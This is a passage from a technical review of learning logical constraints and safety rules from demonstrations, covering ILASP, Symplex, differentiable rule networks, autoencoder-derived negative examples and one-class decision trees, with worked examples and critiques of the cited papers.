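Before the search can start, somebody has to write the mapping from states to facts, the background knowledge and the mode bias. These inputs can contain much of the answer. In the Towers of Hanoi, the predicate "on" and the comparison of sizes leave little to discover except the direction of the inequality. The mode bias for the junction with lights included the state of the lights but not cars on the right, and the mode bias for the priority junction included cars on the right but not the lights, so ILASP never had to learn which of the two mattered.

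Giving the learner every predicate that might be relevant would be a fairer test, but 20 true-or-false predicates, each of which can be present, negated or absent, allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible constraints. Every version of ILASP that Law and colleagues describe begins by building the whole list of candidate rules. Later versions are better at handling many examples and mislabelled ones, but no better at handling long lists of candidate rules. A related system, FastLAS, builds a much smaller list that is guaranteed to contain an optimal solution, but its original version could not learn recursive rules or invent new predicates.

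Methods still normally start from hand-written predicates. For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses ILP to describe what trained agents do, starting from user-defined predicates. Other methods learn the predicates from images or sensor data.

### When a demonstration breaks a rule

The 2023 method still assumes that every demonstration obeys the rules, which was true of SUMO's controllers but would not be true of many real drivers. Suppose one recorded driver enters the junction from the west on red. The inference step can no longer mark this action as forbidden, because it skips everything that occurs in a demonstration. ILASP must also keep the action possible, because it is now a positive example. The method can still learn the red-light rules for the other three roads, but not the one for the western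 road. If the program had a single red-light rule for all roads, this recording would rule it out or force ILASP to add conditions that exclude this case. A bad recording therefore spoils a general rule more easily than a list of separate cases.

Baert and colleagues argue that people can read the program and notice when it has learned bad behaviour. This works best when a rule is plainly wrong, but here the reader would see 12 sensible rules and have to notice that a thirteenth was missing.

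ILASP itself can tolerate bad examples. A user can give each example a penalty for being left unexplained, and ILASP then minimises the length of the program plus the penalties for unexplained examples. The red-light rule for the western road has three literals. Suppose the penalty is 2 for the bad recording and 10 for a negative example. Learning the rule leaves the recording unexplained, for a total of 3 + 2 = 5, while omitting the rule leaves the negative example unexplained, for a total of 10, so ILASP learns the rule. If the penalty for the recording is 20, the totals are 23 and 10, and ILASP leaves the rule out. If the user sets no penalty for an example, ILASP must explain it, as *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) points out. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses examples with penalties to learn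 reward machines, which describe a task as a series of stages.

Penalties would only partly fix the 2023 method. The inference step would still skip the red-light violation, so ILASP would have no negative example from the western road to weigh against the bad recording. That step would also have to change, perhaps by skipping only actions that are common in the demonstrations. Baert and colleagues suggested using probabilistic logic to relax the assumption, but did not test it.

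### Rules with exceptions

Even a correct rule can be too rigid. If a deep pothole blocks the road, a car that is never allowed to leave the road cannot reach its destination.

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, address this with a similar loop. A deep Q-learner, which estimates the value of actions with a neural network instead of a table, finds an action that it considers best but that no expert took. ACUITY, an ILP system that people can interact with, generalises from such actions to a rule. The rule then lowers the agent's reward for forbidden actions instead of deleting them. In the SUMO simulator, Symplex learned these two rules, among others (with the variables renamed here):

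invalid(A) if at(A, X, Y) and go(A, D) and move(X, Y, D, X2, Y2) and not onRoad(X2, Y2)

invalid(A) if at(A, X, Y) and go(A, D) and atJunction(X, Y, D) and traffic_light(A, red)

A is a state-action pair, X and Y give the car's position, and D is its direction of travel. The first rule forbids the car to move to a cell that is off the road. It does roughly what the nine rules in the 2023 program do, because the predicate "move" supplies the cell where the car will end up. The second rule covers red lights on every road.

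Deane and Ray then added demonstrations from a larger grid with a pothole in the northern road. Symplex learned a further rule about the pothole and gave it a larger penalty, as it does with every new rule. Suppose the penalty is 5 for each step off the road and 20 for driving into the pothole, and the reward for reaching the goal is 50. A detour of three steps off the road has a total penalty of 15, so the agent takes it. If the detour took five steps, the penalty would be 25, and the agent would drive into the pothole instead. If the rules were hard constraints, the agent could take neither route.

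The pothole rule is a reminder that a short formula can still be hard to read:

invalid(A) if at(A, X, Y) and beforePothole(X, Y, D) and not go(A, D)

Deane and Ray do not define D. It must be the direction that leads around the pothole, because if it were the direction of the pothole, the rule would forbid everything except driving into it.

A larger problem is that none of the printed rules contains the exception. One rule requires staying on the road, another specifies what to do at a pothole, and only their penalties determine which takes priority. These penalties depend on when Symplex learned each rule, which is a poor guide to importance. If it learned a rule about red lights before one about a minor courtesy, the courtesy rule would carry the larger penalty. *Symplex* is a three-page extended abstract that presents a case study without violation rates or comparisons with other methods.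 It shows that graded penalties can produce an exception, but not how reliably. In a longer paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Deane and Ray give constraints weights to handle norms that may conflict.

People who write rules by hand often mark which ones can be overridden. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) strictly forbids rolling past a stop sign, but lets other considerations override the ban on exceeding a low speed limit by more than 5 mph. ILASP can learn such a ranking from examples of a user's preferences. In a journey-planning example by Law and colleagues, it learned that the user's priorities were, in order, to avoid walking through high-crime areas, to take few buses and to walk as little as possible. This order is explicit in the learned program, so a reader does not have to infer it from a set of penalties.

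Another option is to write the exception into the rule, as in "stay on the road unless there is a pothole ahead". ACUITY's user can encourage this by adding an informative example, or by rejecting a proposed rule and pointing to a predicate for the search to consider. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar process for agents based on language models. It starts with safety rules written by experts and recordings that people have labelled safe or unsafe. When a rule blocks something safe, ILASP searches for predicates that distinguish the false alarms from real dangers, and the program tries adding them as exceptions. For example, a ban on destructive file commands might gain the condition "unless the file is temporary". When the rules miss a danger, the program can add a new clause.

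In tests with agents that run computer code, this reduced false alarms from 31 to 2 and missed dangers from 1 to 0. Ma and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.98 for these agents and 0.93 for simulated household robots. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of dangers caught. The robot score covers all 52 unsafe recordings in the robot data, so it must include some that the program had already seen. In a separate test on the 30% of tasks that the researchers had set aside, the scores were 0.96 for the code agents and 0.84 for the robots. The method also had examples of unsafe behaviour that people had labelled, an advantage that demonstrations do not offer.

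Exceptions to a rule can have their own exceptions. An ambulance may cross on red, but not while somebody is on the crossing. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, observes that finding all the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force can be harder than writing the norm itself, and proposes an algorithm to extract these reasons from data. Learning the reasons from demonstrations would require recordings of each unusual case, such as an ambulance crossing on red and an ambulance waiting at a red light because somebody is on the crossing.

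## Training logical formulas by gradient descent

ILASP starts from a list of candidate rules, which soon becomes too long. Gradient descent can instead start from a network whose weights represent a mixture of many formulas. It adjusts all the weights together in small steps until they represent one formula.

An ordinary logical formula is hard to train by gradient descent because it has no useful gradient. Suppose a program has to learn the threshold t in the rule "gap > t" for cars driving at 50 km/h. It has recordings of permitted gaps of 27, 31 and 40 metres, and negative examples of 18 and 22 metres. With t = 30, the rule misclassifies only the gap of 27 metres. Changing t to 29 or 30.5 still leaves one mistake, so the slope of the error is zero and doesn't show that t should be lower. The error stays at one mistake until t drops below 27, where it jumps to zero.

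### Degrees of truth

Relaxation lets truth values lie between 0 and 1, as in the alarm example. A common choice is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The rule "gap > t" then becomes:

σ((gap − t) / τ)

The temperature τ sets how gradual the change is. With t = 30 and τ = 2, the gap of 27 metres has a truth value of 0.18, and lowering t to 29 raises it to 0.27. The error now shrinks as the threshold is lowered, so gradient descent can follow the slope. At a very low temperature, the sigmoid is almost as abrupt as the original rule, and the slope disappears again except very close to the threshold.

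### The Relational Rule Network

*Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (Kusters, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a whole DNF formula from relaxed parts. Its Relational Rule Network has one layer for the literals, one for the "and" clauses and one for the final "or". The network needs examples of two classes, which in constraint learning could be demonstrated behaviour and inferred negative examples.

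Each literal in the first layer is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant, divided by the temperature and passed through a sigmoid. It represents a half-space, which is everything on one side of a straight boundary. With a weight of 1 on the gap, −0.5 on the speed and a constant of 0, the literal is "gap − 0.5 × speed > 0", the safe-gap rule from the drive behind the lorry. Rectangles could only approximate this rule's boundary with a staircase. The table shows the literal's truth value at the first three steps of that drive as the temperature falls.

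| Step | Speed (km/h) | Gap (m) | Gap − 0.5 × speed | τ = 5 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 52 | 12 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80 | 35 | −5 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 50 | 27 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The second layer combines literals into clauses. If φᵢ is the truth value of literal i and wᵢ is its weight in a clause, the value of the clause is:

z = 1 − min(Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − φᵢ), 1)

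A weight of 1 selects a literal and a weight of 0 leaves it out. The layer adds up how far each selected literal falls short of 1 (true), subtracts the total from 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. If two selected literals have values of 0.9 and 0.8, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.2, and the clause has a value of 0.7. When all values are exactly 0 or 1, a single false selected literal makes the clause false, as in ordinary logic.

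The third layer multiplies each clause's value by its weight and outputs the largest product. For example, if two clauses have values of 0.7 and 0.3 and weights of 0.9 and 1, the products are 0.63 and 0.3, so the layer outputs 0.63.

The weights in the second and third layers have to end up at 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs weights that can vary continuously. Each weight is therefore σ(u/τ). Training adjusts u, which can be any real number, and lowers the temperature τ by 0.5% per epoch (one pass through the data). Starting from 1, τ would take about 1,840 epochs to reach 0.0001. By then, nearly every positive u gives a weight of 1 and nearly every negative u a weight of 0, so people can read the formula from the signs of u. A positive u includes the literal in the clause, or the clause in the formula.

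The formula has no negation operator. Training can learn the opposite half-space where negation is needed, but someone must supply the negation of a predefined literal, such as "indicator off" for "indicator on".

### Clauses that stop learning

If a clause has three selected literals with values of 0.4, their shortfalls from 1 add up to 1.8. The layer caps this sum at 1, so the clause's value is 0. Raising one literal to 0.5 reduces the sum to 1.7, and the clause stays at 0. Small changes to its literals or weights don't affect the output, so the example gives them no gradient. The layer has the "non-zero derivatives" that Kusters and colleagues describe only while the sum is below 1. If the example shows permitted driving that the clause should cover, the clause gets no correction from it, even though its value is 0 instead of 1.

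The problem grows quickly with the length of the clause. When all the weights are 1, the layer computes the standard Łukasiewicz conjunction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) examines this operation along with many others. If n literals have random values between 0 and 1, the conjunction has a nonzero gradient for only 1/n! of the combinations. That is half of them for two literals, one in 120 for five and one in 3.6 million for ten. Smaller weights help, but not always enough. If ten literals and their weights all start at 0.5, the sum is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the clause starts at 0.

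The network can still learn, probably because of other parts of the training procedure. The loss includes a penalty on the weights, intended to keep the formula short, and this penalty has a gradient even when the clause is stuck. In the example, it would push the weights below 0.2, where the sum drops under 1 and the data influence the weights again. Until then, the penalty lowers the weights of useful and useless literals alike. Kusters and colleagues also restart the network from random weights every 10,000 epochs and keep the version with the lowest training loss.

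The "or" layer has a milder version of the problem. Because it outputs only the largest value, each example corrects only one clause.

There are other ways to relax "and":

| Operation | 0.9 and 0.8 | Three literals at 0.4 | Gradient for the three literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | 0 | none |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 for one literal, none for the others |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.064 | 0.16 for each |

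With the product, every literal has a gradient, but the gradient is small in long clauses. With ten literals at 0.5, the gradient for each is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) compared the three operations in a different rule learner, with 200 random starts on each of 20 small tasks. On learning the relation "son" from a family tree, the product succeeded in every run, the minimum in 94.5% and Łukasiewicz in none. The product was usually the best or joint best, but on recognising multiples of five it succeeded in only 14% of runs, compared with 35% for the minimum. Many of these tasks need rules that refer to themselves, so the figures do not apply directly to the Relational Rule Network.

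### Accuracy and length

Kusters and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary neural network and with RIPPER, a 1995 rule learner whose clauses consist of literals that each test one measurement. They used four public data sets whose true rules are unknown. The last two columns give the number of clauses and the average number of literals per clause.

| Data set | Accuracy, rule network | Accuracy, RIPPER | Accuracy, ordinary network | Length, rule network | Length, RIPPER |
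|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 6 × 3.3 | 27 × 6.0 |
| Heloc | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 3 × 2.0 | 12 × 5.2 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2 × 3.5 | 20 × 4.7 |
| House | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 5 × 2.2 | 41 × 7.0 |

On the House data, the rule network's formula has about 11 literals and RIPPER's has about 287. Counting literals somewhat overstates how much simpler the rule network's formula is, because one of its literals can contain every measurement, each with its own coefficient.

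The learned rules seem to be short mostly because of the sloping literals, not because the "and" and "or" layers are trained by gradient descent. On four artificial problems with known rules, RIPPER needed 22, 15, 23 and 15 clauses. It needed 3, 2, 5 and 3 when Kusters and colleagues gave it the literals their network had learned.

The network was at least 99% accurate on five artificial problems. On the two hardest, it stayed close to the best possible result when the researchers randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels. Negative examples inferred from demonstrations are a harder test because their errors are not random.

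High accuracy can also hide a misplaced boundary. This is the true rule in the fifth problem, where all the inputs lie between 0 and 1:

(x₄ < 0.2 and x₀ > 0.5x₁) or (0.2x₁ + 0.5x₃ > 0.5) or (x₀ < 0.2)

And this is the learned formula, rearranged slightly:

(x₄ < 0.2 and x₀ > 0.6x₁ − 0.1) or (0.4x₁ + x₃ > 1) or (x₀ < 0.2)

The second and third clauses are correct, but the first is too permissive. At x₁ = 0.6, for example, the true rule requires x₀ to exceed 0.30, while the learned one requires only 0.26. Few random test points fall in the narrow strip between the two boundaries, so the error lowers accuracy only slightly. But if the formula described permitted behaviour, an agent that earned more reward near the boundary could spend much of its time in that strip.

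### When the formula matches the network

Kusters and colleagues prove that the second and third layers compute exactly the extracted DNF if every literal and every weight is 0 or 1. At a high temperature, the weights are fractional, so the network and the formula can disagree. Suppose a clause has one selected literal, which is true, and ten others with u = −2.2. The extracted clause leaves out those ten because their u is negative, so it is true. But at a temperature of 1, each of the ten has a weight of about 0.1. If all ten are false, the shortfalls add up to 1 and the network gives the clause a value of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the ten weights are practically zero, and the network agrees with the formula. Kusters and colleagues found the remaining difference negligible at a temperature of 0.0001.

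Tidying the formula can introduce a new difference. For the fifth problem, the raw result had six clauses and contained literals such as:

−0.7x₀ − 0.7x₁ − x₂ − 0.2x₃ − 0.8x₄ > −1173

With inputs between 0 and 1, this is always true, so deleting it changes nothing. Kusters and colleagues also delete coefficients smaller than 2.5% of the largest one in the same literal, which does change the formula. The effect is small when inputs are between 0 and 1, but if an input were a speed of 100 km/h, deleting a coefficient of 0.02 would change the sum by 2. The simplified formula therefore needs its own accuracy test.

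Some related networks have weights of different sizes even at the end of training. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a node with five conditions, whose weights have absolute values 6, 2, 2, 2 and 6. The node adds these values for the conditions that hold, subtracts them for those that fail, and then subtracts 12. It counts as true if the result is positive. If all five conditions hold, the result is 6. If one condition with weight 2 fails, the result is 2, and if two fail, it is −2. If a condition with weight 6 fails, the result is at most −6. The node therefore requires both conditions with weight 6 and at least two of the three with weight 2.

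The usual extraction method removes weights below a threshold and makes the rest equal. The best formula it can produce here is a single clause that requires all five conditions. If the node describes forbidden situations, that formula permits some that the network forbids, namely those in which exactly one condition with a small weight fails.

Baugh and colleagues instead split the node into three clauses, one for each pair of small conditions. On a mushroom data set, where the network had a perfect F1 score before extraction, the old method reduced the score by 0.316 and splitting reduced it by 0.029. Splitting also did better on eight of the other nine data sets. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a node, and it does not work well on the "or" layer, which Baugh and colleagues still round in the old way. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) discusses a stricter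 version of the nodes that is closer to true-or-false logic, but finds it harder to train.

### Rules with variables

All these networks use fixed inputs, such as the gap to whatever is ahead. Evans and Grefenstette developed differentiable inductive logic programming to learn first-order rules by gradient descent. The user supplies a template, which sets how many extra variables a rule may contain and whether it may use invented predicates. The program generates every clause that fits the template, so it again relies on a list of candidates, but gradient descent adjusts all their weights at once.

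Consider step 1 of the drive, when the car is too close to the lorry and the faster van is in the other lane. A program is learning the predicate unsafe(X), where X is the car and Y can be any other vehicle. It has three candidate rules:

- A: unsafe(X) if ahead_in_lane(Y, X) and close(Y, X)
- B: unsafe(X) if ahead_in_lane(Y, X) and faster(Y, X)
- C: unsafe(X) if close(Y, X) and faster(Y, X)

Suppose ahead_in_lane, close and faster have truth values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for the lorry, and 0.1, 0.9 and 1 for the van. The program multiplies the truth values of the two conditions for each vehicle and keeps the larger result. It also converts the candidates' weights into probabilities that add up to 1. If the weights are 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are e²/(e² + 2), or about 0.79, for A and about 0.11 each for B and C.

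| Candidate | Lorry | Van | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The prediction is the weighted average of the results, 0.67. If the label is "unsafe", training raises the weights of A and C, whose results are above the average, and lowers the weight of B. C's weight rises only because a fast van happened to be nearby. Rejecting C requires another example in which a fast van passes in the next lane, the road ahead is clear and the label is "safe".

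The real system can chain several reasoning steps in this way, so rules can use the conclusions of other rules. It can also learn recursive rules, such as one that defines when two points on a map are connected.

After training, Evans and Grefenstette keep every clause with a probability above 0.1. In the table, that would be all three, although the network relies mainly on A. The extracted program matches the network only if training settles on a single definition, which it did on error-free data unless it got stuck. On some tasks it got stuck in most runs, so Evans and Grefenstette suggest repeating training many times and choosing the run with the lowest training loss. But the method tolerates wrong labels without a separate penalty for each example. With 10% of the labels wrong, its error was close to zero on five of six tasks.

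### Memory and templates

The system uses a lot of memory. It defines each predicate by two clauses and stores a weight for every possible pair, so two lists of 100 clauses need 10,000 weights. It also stores a truth value for every combination of objects. With 20 vehicles, each predicate with two arguments needs 400 values, and each with three would need 8,000. Evans and Grefenstette therefore allowed at most two arguments, so no single predicate can describe a car merging between two others.

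Narrow templates save memory, but they supply part of the answer in advance, as the mode bias does in ILASP. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk, 2022) tested this by replacing the original templates with generic ones. The original system learned to compute the length of a list in 92.5% of runs, but with generic templates it never succeeded. Generic templates also use a lot of memory, because the number of weights grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of templates, so doubling the templates multiplies the weights by about 32.

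Purgał and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed by giving a weight to each literal instead of each pair of clauses. This let them add many invented predicates, which gave gradient descent more ways to reach a solution. Their system recognised multiples of five in 61% of runs, but did poorly on the seemingly simpler relation Y = X + 4. The learned programs are harder to check because they contain many invented predicates with no predefined meaning.

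Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022) learn rules without templates in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*. They represent each rule as a row of numbers that add up to 1. A rule with two conditions might have two entries of 0.5, so the total for a situation reaches 1 only if both conditions hold. Their method still assumes that the variables in a rule form a chain, and the user has to set the number of extra variables. It also treats everything missing from the positive examples as negative, which is risky with demonstrations.

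*ANDRE* (2026) also learns first-order rules without templates. It learns the probabilities that each predicate is included, negated or left out. It computes "and" and "or" using attention, which weights inputs by relevance, to reduce the vanishing gradients that hamper other rule learners. Additional losses push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and keep the variables connected, so that the result is a valid rule.

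### Training a network to answer questions

Another approach trains only a neural network by gradient descent and uses a symbolic program to build the formula. In *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to classify complete and partial solutions as acceptable or unacceptable. A program called FastCA then goes through a list of candidate constraints. For each one, it constructs a small case that violates the constraint and runs the network on it. If the network classifies the case as acceptable, FastCA discards the candidate. Otherwise, it adds a constraint on the candidate's variables to the formula.

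In Sudoku, for example, a candidate constraint might be that two particular cells must differ, and its test case has the same digit in both. There are 19,440 candidates and 810 true constraints. When every answer was correct, FastCA needed about 18,000 questions and took under seven minutes. With the best network, it recovered the constraints perfectly.

However, Belmecheri and colleagues had trained that network on permitted and forbidden combinations for each true constraint, which required knowing something about the constraints in advance. Demonstrations would not provide these combinations. When they trained the network only on complete solutions and non-solutions, it could not classify the small cases, and FastCA's precision fell to zero on all ten problems. A mixture of complete and partial examples gave accuracies from 81% to 98%. Expert demonstrations are more like the complete solutions,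 without the non-solutions.

### Imposing a known formula

Many researchers use similar relaxations when they already have the formula. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes a network that labels road scenes and a rule that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the network labels something as a crossing car, the rule produces a loss, and the gradient changes the network's predictions. In a rule learner, the predictions or measurements usually stay fixed and the gradient changes the formula.

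The choice of relaxation also affects how well training works. Van Krieken and colleagues got the best results from combinations of operations that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. An alternative is to calculate the exact probability that the formula is true by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of truth values that satisfy it. This can take too long for large formulas, and according to AIhub, counting only some of the combinations can reverse the direction of the gradient, so that training makes some predictions worse.

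A network can also learn to obey a constraint without a formula. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks with known constraints and compared several ways of enforcing them. Using a solver to find the nearest permitted output worked better than adding approximate correction layers to the network. But on tasks with true-or-false outputs, the most accurate method was a network that predicted the outputs one after another and never received the constraint. It learned the pattern from the data and almost never violated it, but it produced no formula to inspect.

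## Learning rules over continuous measurements

Training a rule network requires examples of both permitted and forbidden behaviour, but recordings of experts show only permitted behaviour. When the recordings consist of continuous measurements, such as speeds and distances, a program can either generate the missing negative examples or describe the permitted behaviour closely and forbid everything else. Researchers at Ghent University tried both approaches in 2023, and each produces a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

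### Negative examples from an autoencoder

*Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) generates negative examples with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The distance between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. If the network trains only on states that experts visited, it learns to rebuild those states well and usually has a larger error on unfamiliar ones. Suppose experts cross a field by walking along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side. The network might rebuild the familiar point (12, 3) as (11.8, 3.2), an error of 0.3, but rebuild the unfamiliar point (5, 12) as (11, 9), an error of 6.7.

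The method has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the experts' states.
2. Train a nominal policy in a model of the environment without the constraints, and record its trajectories.
3. Run the states from both sets of trajectories through the autoencoder. A high reconstruction error marks a state as probably forbidden.
4. Train the rule network of Kusters and colleagues to predict these labels from the measurements.

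Only states that the nominal policy visits and experts avoid therefore become negative examples. The neural method of Anwar and colleagues also treats states that both visit as negative examples.

However, the method runs these steps only once. If the shortest route crosses one forbidden area and the second-shortest crosses another, the nominal policy enters only the first area, so the method gets no negative examples from the second. Methods that retrain the agent after each discovery would find the second area in the next round.

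### A rule for one closed area

Baert and colleagues tested the method on a single task. An agent has to get from the bottom left corner of a flat area to the top right corner in as few steps as possible, but part of the area is closed. The experts were agents that the researchers had trained with the true constraint. The rule network had room for 10 literals and 25 clauses, but the formula it learned has one clause with two literals. It describes the forbidden area, so "true" means a violation:

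x < 10.9 and y > 7.6

The intersection over union of this area and the true one is 0.86, which means that the area both shapes cover is 86% of the area that at least one of them covers. This figure does not show whether the rule forbids too little ground, which is dangerous, or too much, which is only inconvenient. If the learned area lay entirely inside the true one, the rule would leave 14% of the true area open. If the learned area contained the true one, the rule would close extra ground equal to 16% of the true area.

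The rule also covers the top left corner, which an agent on the shortest route has little reason to enter. The network therefore had few examples there, if any, and the rule covers the corner only because its two literals extend that far. This was correct here, but a rule this simple would also have forbidden the corner if entering it had been allowed.

The researchers then replaced some of the demonstrations with trajectories that ignored the constraint and took the direct route.

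| Demonstrations that break the rule | Learned forbidden area | Overlap with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method can learn appropriate constraints when up to 20% of the demonstrations violate them. The result at 10% supports this, but calling an overlap of 0.67 at 20% "appropriate" is generous. Between 0% and 20%, the lower boundary moved from 7.6 to 4.4 and the overlap fell, which means that much of the newly forbidden strip must have been permitted in reality. At 30%, the boundary instead jumped to 13.8, which wrongly permitted most of the forbidden area.

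This jump matters because developers seldom know how many of their real recordings break the rule, so they could not tell whether their formula was too strict or far too permissive. The jump probably happens partly because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the states on the direct route once enough demonstrations use it. That would explain the collapse at 30%, but not why the forbidden area grew at lower percentages. The paper gives only one rule for each percentage, so chance may also affect where the jump occurs.

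Even so, the method handles bad recordings better than the ILASP-based method, in which a single recorded violation prevents the program from marking that action as forbidden. The evidence comes from one two-dimensional task with one closed area, and the researchers did not train an agent to obey the learned rule.

### Drawing boxes around permitted behaviour

The second approach needs no negative examples. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses the one-class tree introduced in *A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation* (Itani, Lecron and Fortemps, 2018). A one-class tree draws boxes around the examples of a single class and leaves everything else outside, whereas an ordinary decision tree divides all possible inputs between two or more classes.

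The tree looks at one measurement at a time and estimates how common each value is. It does this by placing a small bell curve K of width h on each of the n readings x₁, …, xₙ and averaging them:

f(z) = (1/nh) Σᵢ K((z − xᵢ)/h)

It then turns this density into intervals:

1. It discards values whose density is below a small share of the peak, such as 5%.
2. It splits an interval at a deep dip, for example where the density is less than half the height of the lower neighbouring peak.
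3. It drops intervals that contain very few readings. Itani and colleagues advise against setting this limit above about 2%.
4. It shrinks each remaining interval to the lowest and highest readings inside it.

The tree first cuts the measurement with the lowest score. The scoring uses as many hypothetical outliers as there are readings, spread evenly over the whole range. If interval i contains nᵢ readings and mᵢ hypothetical outliers, the score is the sum of nᵢmᵢ/(nᵢ + mᵢ) over all intervals.

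Suppose there are 100 readings from a road 8 metres wide. In 60 of them the car is 1.5 to 2 metres from the right edge, and in 40 it is 5.5 to 6 metres away. Each interval covers a sixteenth of the width and so contains 6.25 imaginary outliers, which gives a score of 5.7 + 5.4 = 11.1. The speeds run from 70 to 120 km/h without a dip, out of a possible range of 0 to 150. That single interval contains 33.3 outliers and scores 25. The tree therefore cuts on position first, which separates the two lanes, and then repeats the procedure on the readings in each lane. The result might be:

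(position from 1.5 to 2 and speed from 70 to 90) or (position from 5.5 to 6 and speed from 90 to 120)

The formula is a readable description of the recordings but a poor traffic rule. None of the readings comes from a lane change, so a car that obeyed the formula could never change lanes.

Looking at one measurement at a time can also make the formula too permissive. Suppose careful drivers always keep a gap in metres of slightly more than half their speed in km/h, from 16 metres at 30 km/h to 51 metres at 100 km/h. If all speeds in that range are equally common, neither speed nor gap has a dip in its density, so the tree draws one large box. The most dangerous combination in the box is a gap of 16 metres at 100 km/h, which the formula permits even though no driver did it. With suitable negative examples, a rule network could learn the sloping boundary instead.

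Baert and colleagues expect the tree to tolerate a small number of violations in the recordings, because it discards rare values. They tested the autoencoder by adding violations, but did not do the same for the tree. If 10% of the readings showed cars on the hard shoulder, the tree would probably learn a separate box for the shoulder, and the resulting rule would allow driving there.

### From the tree to a formula

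Baert and colleagues illustrate the next step with an agent that travels from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9). The experts go right along the bottom and then up, around a forbidden area. The tree has two boxes. One covers x from 0.1 to 0.7 and y from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other covers x from 0.7 to 0.9 and y from 0.1 to 0.9. The formula describes everything outside them:

- x < 0.1
- or x > 0.9
- or (0.1 < x < 0.7 and y < 0.1)
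- or (0.1 < x < 0.7 and y > 0.3)
- or (0.7 < x < 0.9 and y < 0.1)
- or (0.7 < x < 0.9 and y > 0.9)

The paper's general definition differs from this formula. It forbids any value outside at least one interval, when it should forbid only values outside all of them. It would forbid x = 0.5 because it is outside the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, and x = 0.8 because it is outside the interval from 0.1 to 0.7. The worked example uses the correct version, but anyone implementing the method from the definition has to correct it first.

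An agent then trains with a cost of 1 whenever the formula is true and 0 otherwise. During training, the program counts how often it evaluates each clause and how often the clause is true. Afterwards, it deletes clauses that were true in less than a set share of evaluations, such as one in 1,000. In the example, only one clause survives:

0.1 < x < 0.7 and y > 0.3

An agent heading for the top right corner gains from cutting through this area but has no reason to leave the boxes elsewhere. Pruning therefore restores the comparison with reward-seeking behaviour that the tree leaves out. A clause that the agent keeps violating is more likely to reflect a real constraint than one that only rules out places the agent has no reason to visit.

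The test has two weaknesses. First, training penalizes the agent for violations while the program counts them, so the agent may quickly learn to respect a real constraint and violate it too rarely for the program to keep it. In a run of 10 million steps, an agent could violate a clause nearly 10,000 times and the program would still delete the clause. Second, whether a clause is useful depends on the task. The pruned formula permits x < 0.1, where no expert went, and an agent with a different goal might have a reason to go there. Baert and colleagues do not report how well agents behave when they train with a pruned formula.

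### A union of boxes is not convex

The paper bases its safety argument on convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each box is convex, but unions generally do not preserve convexity as intersections do, so Baert and colleagues are wrong to argue that the tree's whole safe set must be convex because it is a union of boxes.

In their own example, the formula permits the points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9) but forbids the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.6). The boxes form an L shape, as they must if the safe route goes around an obstacle.

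The argument borrows a guarantee from Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, where convexity does hold. In their work, each point represents a whole policy. Its coordinates are the expected totals of certain features over a trajectory, with later steps counting for less. The true costs must be weighted sums of these features, and each cost has a budget. Suppose one driver speeds for two minutes per journey, another speeds for four, and the budget is five. Somebody who picks one of these driving styles at random each morning speeds for three minutes on average, which is also within the budget. In general, if every demonstrated policy is safe, so is every mixture of them:

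cost of the mixture = Σᵢ λᵢ × cost of policy i ≤ budget

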